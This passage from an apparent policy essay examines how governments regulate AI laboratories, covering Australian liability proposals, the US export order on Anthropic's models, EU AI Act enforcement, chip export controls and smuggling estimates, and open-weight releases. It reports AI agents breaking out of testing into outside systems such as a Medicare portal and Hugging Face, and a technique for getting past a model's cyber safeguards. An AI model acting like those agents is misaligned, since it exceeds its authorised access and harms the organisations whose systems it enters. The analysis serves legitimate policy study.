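A "failure to prevent" offence would mostly avoid the problem. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. Under a 2024 law, a company is guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. Under the proposed AI version, a company's liability would likewise depend on whether it had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. In a case like OpenAI's, the May warnings would be central evidence.

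Detection failed almost completely until OpenAI searched its own records. The portal's operators noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time. It reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. But companies still decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation, that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

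A large fine for silence may not be enough to make companies report intrusions. Suppose a company that reports an intrusion loses *R* in fines and embarrassment, while a company that stays silent pays *F* if somebody finds out, which happens with probability *p*. Reporting is better for the company only when *R* is less than *pF*. If *p* is 2 per cent, a fine of 50 million dollars has an expected cost of only 1 million. This is a good argument for the protection from penalties that companies are expected to receive if they report in time, because that protection lowers *R*.

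Neither the fine nor the protection would affect a company that never searches its records and so has nothing to report. OpenAI's search is expensive, and a competitor could save money by not searching. A reporting law would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their agents, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

Nobody had a clear legal basis for punishing OpenAI in this case. Under the planned law, Australia could put some pressure on the company because it has customers and staff there. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to persuade Australians that it can develop and test its technology there responsibly, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so Australia would have to collect from the company's local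 business or restrict its access to the market.

Either measure could cause trouble with the American government, which has already criticised Australia over its rules for technology firms. Australia also has much less power over a developer with no customers, staff or property in the country. If one of that developer's agents broke into an Australian system, Australia would have to ask the developer's own government to act.

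## Governments regulating AI laboratories in the European Union, the United States and China

On 12 June 2026, one week before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The European Union, China and several American states have passed more detailed laws on AI developers, but they have not yet used them against a leading laboratory nearly as quickly.

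### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempted cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

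Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

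Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

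These tests come from an interested party. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts without seeing that assessment.

The department let some "trusted partners" return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it also agreed to work with the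 government on "protocols and standards" for future models. In less than three weeks, the government obtained commitments that covered much more than the flaw that started the dispute.

### Whether using a model is an export

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that particular exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

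Neither ground fits the order well. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, Canadians as well as Russians. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software was not an export if the customer received no source code or other technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

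Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access to a model might transfer the technology gradually, without anyone copying a file. A foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because, under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though an expert can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

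The procedure also drew criticism. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent the Commerce Department twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks whether other models had the same capability and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Kessler told the House committee that Commerce Department letters of this kind need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

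A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether the order was lawful. A laboratory that refused to comply might have won in court. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and a federal judge blocked the designation as "classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for protected speech (Centre for Future Generations, 2026).

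### Voluntary tests and state laws

Ten days before the letter, an executive order had told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

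The June letter thus backed a voluntary scheme with a threat. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The government has published no standard for sending such letters, so a company cannot know in advance what would trigger another, and a later administration could decide never to send one.

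State laws set firmer rules but impose smaller penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety plan and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation.

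The law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can count only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, may therefore have had no duty to tell California about the Medicare breach, and the law would not have required it to tell Australia in any case.

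New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. A 2025 Illinois law bans companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to 10,000 dollars per violation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of them would hold back American companies.

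The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies could also lead to penalties, but only slowly. The commission usually has to obtain an order against an unfair practice first, and can seek civil penalties only if the company breaks the order.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's main source of power over American laboratories is its market. Its AI Act, which came into force in 2024, applies to any company that places a model on that market, wherever the company is based. The Next Web notes that providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

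Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the duties are lighter for some open models. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks.

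These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrections and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Companies can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties, refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

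A company with sales of 40 billion dollars a year would risk a fine of up to 1.2 billion. An 18-day withdrawal of products that bring in half its sales would cost it about 1 billion, nearly as much as the largest fine. But the EU could remove a model only from its own market, so the loss would normally be smaller than under an American order with worldwide effect.

Many developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Under the Code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. OpenAI took weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. Even a prompt report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which might then have had to alert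 the Australian government.

The office has limited staff for such work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to dangerous models, and held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

### The research exemption

In August, the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

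In October the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews article, reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests covered the security of testing environments, outside evaluation of models and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

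Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these cases, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the whole episode. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* responds that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers them applicable once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face.

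The wording gives the Commission some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. The opposing argument is that "real-world testing" means a planned trial, and that an accident does not place a product on the market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes another possible theory, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research. This theory may be stronger, because providers of models with systemic risk must consider risks that arise during development. The Commission would still have to connect that duty to a model that the company had already placed on the market.

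Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. If the companies' reading of the exemption is accepted, a laboratory could build and test its most dangerous systems for years before the Act applied to them. The Commission's reading would let it punish an escape but would give it little power to inspect the laboratory beforehand.

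A company can also keep its products out of Europe. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened. In 2024 Meta chose not to release an image-processing model in Europe, mainly because of a dispute over data protection law. The EU also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed to share it in June 2026. A company that withdraws loses customers, so this is an expensive way to avoid regulation. Withdrawal would not protect Europeans from a foreign laboratory's agents, and the EU would have lost its usual means of pressure on that laboratory.

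### China's filing system

China controls the release of AI products more tightly than either the EU or the United States. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can have other agencies block it.

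A 2024 technical standard sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. The company must draw at least 4,000 items at random from its training data, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions, and refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

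These tests mostly concern what a model writes, and many of the banned categories are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules do reach private companies, however. The regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse.

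The interim rules do not apply to research and development that companies do not offer to the public. An earlier draft, published in April 2023, would have covered development as well and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version softened these demands and added support for innovation. The revision came while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, though officials never publicly tied each change to foreign competition.

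China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, addresses more of the dangers that worry advocates of a world sovereign. The 2025 edition discussed loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The framework is not binding, so a laboratory that ignores it breaks the law only if another law covers the same conduct. The Chinese state has other ways to make companies obey, as its 2021 campaign against digital platforms showed, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it uses them for safety.

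### What each government can see and punish

Inspecting a laboratory's training and testing is much harder than checking a product on sale, and all the regimes are weakest there.

| Regime | Training and internal testing | Release | Use after release | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Disputed for unreleased models | Documents, risk assessment, possible evaluation | Reports of serious incidents | Withdrawal from the EU market; fines up to 3% of worldwide sales |
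| US federal government | Voluntary early access before release | No general approval; export licence by letter | FTC action against unfair practices | Licence requirement, which in June led to a worldwide shutdown |
| California | Summaries of risk from internal use | Published safety plan and reports | Reports of critical incidents, narrowly defined | Penalties up to 1 million dollars per violation |
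| China | Exempt if not offered to the public; training data checked at filing | Security assessment and filing | Duties on content; removal of services | Suspension or blocking of a service |

In both main cases of 2026, governments depended on private companies for their first information. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and OpenAI disclosed what its own agents had done. No on-site government inspection was reported in either case. The EU has the broadest legal power to request information, but it must first know what to request. Of the four jurisdictions, only California requires regular reports on the risks of internal models, and its law leaves companies to assess those risks themselves.

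### Control and fear of losing a race

The events of June are strong evidence that AI laboratories are not beyond state control. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at 965 billion dollars, withdrew its most advanced products within days of their release because of one letter, although it thought the government was mistaken. China can keep a service off its market, and no company is known to have refused the European Commission's binding requests. The evidence suggests that a government has the most control over a laboratory when it has legal authority over the company's headquarters. Most countries have no such laboratory, and some are such small markets that a company would lose little by leaving.

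Washington froze exports during a competition with China that it describes as vital, contrary to the other claim, that governments will not use their power because they fear losing a race for AI. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that investors and technology leaders warned that the freeze gave Chinese rivals time to catch up. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited safeguards and cooperation, but he also said the work had strengthened American leadership in AI, so it is difficult to tell how much the race argument influenced the decision.

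The June order was also compatible with racing. Like the government's controls on advanced chips, it was meant to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners, and it did not require Anthropic to stop training models. The company lost sales and its foreign staff lost access to the models, but its research could continue. The order would not have prevented the Medicare breach a week later, because it concerned access to Anthropic's products and OpenAI's agent was an internal model.

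The European Commission risks less in an AI race because the companies it is questioning are American, but it does risk US retaliation. After it fined Google 1 billion dollars under another law in July, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. A European government would be under more pressure to hold back if the company were from its own country. The Commission is partly shielded from that pressure because it acts for 27 countries, most of which have no leading AI developer.

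Fear of a race may explain why all these governments regulate products more strictly than research. But products are also easier to find, and governments regulated them more strictly long before AI. If a government halted a dangerous training run by its own leading laboratory while a foreign rival continued, that would be clearer evidence against this explanation. There is no public record of the United States or China doing this.

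## Controlling the chips that private developers need

A developer can hide a training run more easily than the purchase of ten thousand specialised chips. By controlling chip sales, governments can therefore influence AI research before it produces a model, even when the developer is abroad. The United States has used such controls against China since 2022, and several researchers have proposed using them to check whether countries keep an agreement on AI.

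### Why chips give a few states such reach

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers use. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Three firms in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the fast memory the chips need. Google and some other developers design their own chips but still depend on the same kind of factory. The world has only dozens of these factories, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). About five governments could therefore control the supply of the most advanced chips, so the weakest-link problem is much easier here than for a rule that all 193 UN members must enforce.

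Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. Frontier training uses thousands of them for months, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images.

American law reaches chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. Export laws normally cover goods that leave a country, but under this rule a foreign-made item can also come under American export regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that relies on such technology (Faegre Drinker, 2024). TSMC uses American machines, so an advanced chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan may need a licence from Washington before TSMC can ship it to the Chinese customer. Foreign companies usually comply because they need American equipment and customers.

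### Controls on China and the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 too, but it relented in July. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Nvidia's Chinese customers had to screen their own users. The chips also faced a 25 per cent tariff on their way through the United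 States.

Few of them reached their buyers. In July 2026 a US official described exports so far as "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia, which had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation in one quarter, then stopped the shipments without explaining why.

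The licences did not guarantee careful screening. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes an approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building when New York Times reporters visited. The company's owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which American rules appeared to allow. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's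 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from about 20 other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Chips already abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. This resembles banks' "know your customer" duty, but it concerns the customer's nationality, not what the customer is training.

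The November rule also puts pressure on possible safe havens. It requires licences for most advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and Commerce may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister had said a week earlier that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. Like the June order to Anthropic, it raises doubt about whether BIS's rules cover remote access, because the bureau used to advise that they did not cover selling computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now argues that its rules have banned such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023. If a court disagreed, the United States could still block new chip sales but might lose control over how foreign owners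 use the chips they already have.

### How many chips get through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power, but only 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the quantities alleged in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 in all, then discounted doubtful cases and allowed for undetected ones. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales.

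The estimate depends heavily on Epoch AI's guess that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of the diverted chips. If they find most of them, the total is near the bottom of the range.

Other estimates are broadly similar but not fully independent. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from that work. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a higher figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put the restricted hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts but did not publish its chip counts. Trade records provide a separate check. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports,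 according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because customs services also classify goods differently.

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In the largest, they charged three people in March 2026 over servers made by the American company Super Micro. They allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company in South-East Asia and that at least $510 million worth reached China. In October they charged a Californian business owner with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Most of these allegations have not been tried in court. The government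 says its fines in all export control cases are 18 times higher than under the previous administration.

Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China, and Singapore is prosecuting the head of a cloud company, who has pleaded not guilty. But selling the chips inside China is not a crime, and no treaty obliges China to help enforce American export law, so the United States depends on catching offenders before the goods arrive.

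The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean police a month later. By late November 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's audit could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Such disputes are hard to settle when the regulator needs the seller's help to count the chips.

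### What a threshold of 10^26 operations means

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10^25 operations) and California's law (10^26) refer to the arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 such operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips working for 90 days, and one of 10^25 about 3,200. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled for about 20 of the larger runs at once, if somebody could bring them all together.

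Regulators like these thresholds because a company can calculate the figure before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. Compute is a rough guide to danger, though. A biology model trained on a small fraction of 10^25 operations might worry a regulator more than a large chatbot. A training threshold also misses capabilities that a developer adds by letting the finished model reason for longer.

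### Checking an agreement through hardware

If governments agreed to limit training runs, each would want to know that companies in the other countries were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating the chips first. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or a secure processor on each chip could prove roughly where the chip is by how quickly it answers servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on tracking chips than buildings, because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

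The next step is "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and inspectors check the records, for example by rerunning part of the work on computers that both sides trust. Suppose a site has 32,000 H100s, which provide about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors confirm that 95 per cent of those hours went to harmless uses, the remaining 3.5 million could supply only 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of what a 10^26-operation run needs.

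Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six kinds of evidence so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once:

- security features inside the chips that log their work
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
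- intelligence gathering by governments

The last three could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers solve several hard problems, such as confirming that a chip runs only the code its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most of their methods need years of development. Both papers assume a powerful state is trying to cheat, so a private company acting alone should be easier to catch. A company with its government's help would be nearly as hard to catch as the government itself.

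The system that Baker and colleagues describe would cover uses of thousands of chips for several months. It would reach frontier developers, the cloud companies that rent them chips, and, during training, publishers of large open-weight models. It would miss a small group that runs or adapts a finished model on a few chips. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave personal computers alone, but admit that a halt on AI development might have to cover them if dangerous models spread or training became cheap enough.

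### When the same capability needs less compute

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. After four years, a developer could do with about 400 H100s in 90 days what now requires 32,000. The run would fall below the EU's threshold after just over two years, although the resulting model would be just as capable.

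Estimates of the rate vary. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. In a 2020 OpenAI study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that it halved every 16 months.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall per year | Time for a 10^26 task to need only 10^24 |
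|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years |
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | 8.9 years |

The same trend weakens the limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. With 750 H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years, so the limit currently rules out frontier training. Once the same capability needs only 10^24 operations, 750 chips could produce it in about 39 days. Inspectors would also have less room for error, because the 5 per cent of unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example would be enough for a dangerous run in under three years. Regulators could lower their thresholds every year, but they would then have to watch many more companies.

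Distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the process further. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics.

The small cost is a little misleading because it leaves out the far greater compute Alibaba had already used to train the open model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues also found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but closed little of the gap in ability. Export controls can do little about distillation that needs only a few chips, so the developer of the original model has to detect and block customers who collect its answers in bulk.

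### Whether compute control lasts

The best argument that compute control will last is that efficiency gains help the richest developers too, so whoever wants the most capable model will probably still need more chips than anyone else. China has struggled to replace foreign chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projected that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent as much in 2027, even on generous assumptions. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

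Chinese developers have also relied heavily on smuggled and rented chips, which the United States is now trying to cut off. Grunewald estimates that these chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Better enforcement could therefore still have a large effect, at least until Chinese factories catch up.

Barnett and colleagues make the strongest claim, that stopping production of new AI chips worldwide might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. They base this on the cost and fragility of chip factories, which rival governments could easily monitor. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year for ten years, existing chips could do about 59,000 times as much work. A delay of decades would therefore require algorithms to improve much more slowly. That is plausible, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but nobody has tested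 it on this scale.

Control over any particular capability is much more likely to be temporary. At the published rates, training a capability that only a few companies can train today would take a hundredth of the compute in roughly three to nine years, and distillation or the release of a comparable open model could put it within reach of small groups sooner. Compute control can give states continuing influence over frontier developers, but it mostly just delays small groups. A delay of a few years could still be valuable if governments used it to improve defences against biological and cyber attacks.

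Governments would also have to agree to use this power for safety. The American controls aim to keep a rival behind, and they don't limit how many chips American laboratories can buy. A limit on training runs would require the United States to let foreign inspectors check its companies, which it has not offered to do.

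## Open-weight models: what can be restrained before and after release

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), people who could never have trained the model can get it, and chip controls lose most of their effect on them. A government with power over the developer can influence the decision to publish. After publication, it has to deal with everyone who holds a copy.

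### What a developer loses by publishing

Requests to a closed model go to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can record them, refuse some, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that publishing a model's weights permanently ends this control. People can copy the weights and run them on private machines that nobody monitors, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

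Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the released weights retain the effects of that training. But anyone who holds the weights can change them. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that people have removed the safeguards of large open models cheaply and within days of release, and that the altered versions circulate on the same public websites as the originals. Removing safeguards can damage a model's abilities, and outsiders do not yet know how well the largest open models resist removal. Hadley knows of no major developer that has tried to remove its own model's safeguards before release and published the result.

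### GLM-5.3 from training to download

Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It made the model by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, partly on exercises in finding software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored 54.4 per cent in the company's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can attack well-protected software. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

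Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for about two weeks to strengthen safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model in the meantime. The company admitted that it could not control what people did with the model after release. No government appears to have ordered the delay.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By 2 September the site had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of a smaller version. Others had already made compressed copies, one of which had 74,544 downloads. The same person may download a file several times, but even a small fraction of these downloads would be too many copies to recall.

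The full model has 753 billion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 377 gigabytes, which just fits in the memory of five H100 chips. Few people have that at home, but the new American limit on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres begins at 750 chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

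Governments had different options at each stage of GLM-5.3's release.

| Stage | Who could act | What they could require or do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | China, as Z.ai's home state; the United States indirectly, through chips | Limits on training for cyber attacks; inspection |
| Restricted access, 14–25 August | China | Government tests, changes to the model, a longer delay or no release |
| Publication, 25 August | China; the EU for its own market; the United States through Hugging Face | Approval; risk assessment; removal from one website |
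| Use through hosting companies | The states where those companies operate | Customer checks, records, a ban on altered versions |
| Private copies | Police wherever the user is | Punishment of misuse, if they find it |

The United States had already put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, but that only restricts what American suppliers may send to the company. It does not stop the company from giving its models away. Washington could have pressed Hugging Face, an American firm, to take the model down, but Chinese websites host such models too.

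The licence was Z.ai's only remaining way to restrain users. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model, with one exception. A business must first pass a security review by Z.ai if it offers other companies direct access to the model and if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above 10 billion dollars in any twelve months. In practice, this condition affects a few giant cloud companies. The licence will not deter somebody planning a cyber attack.

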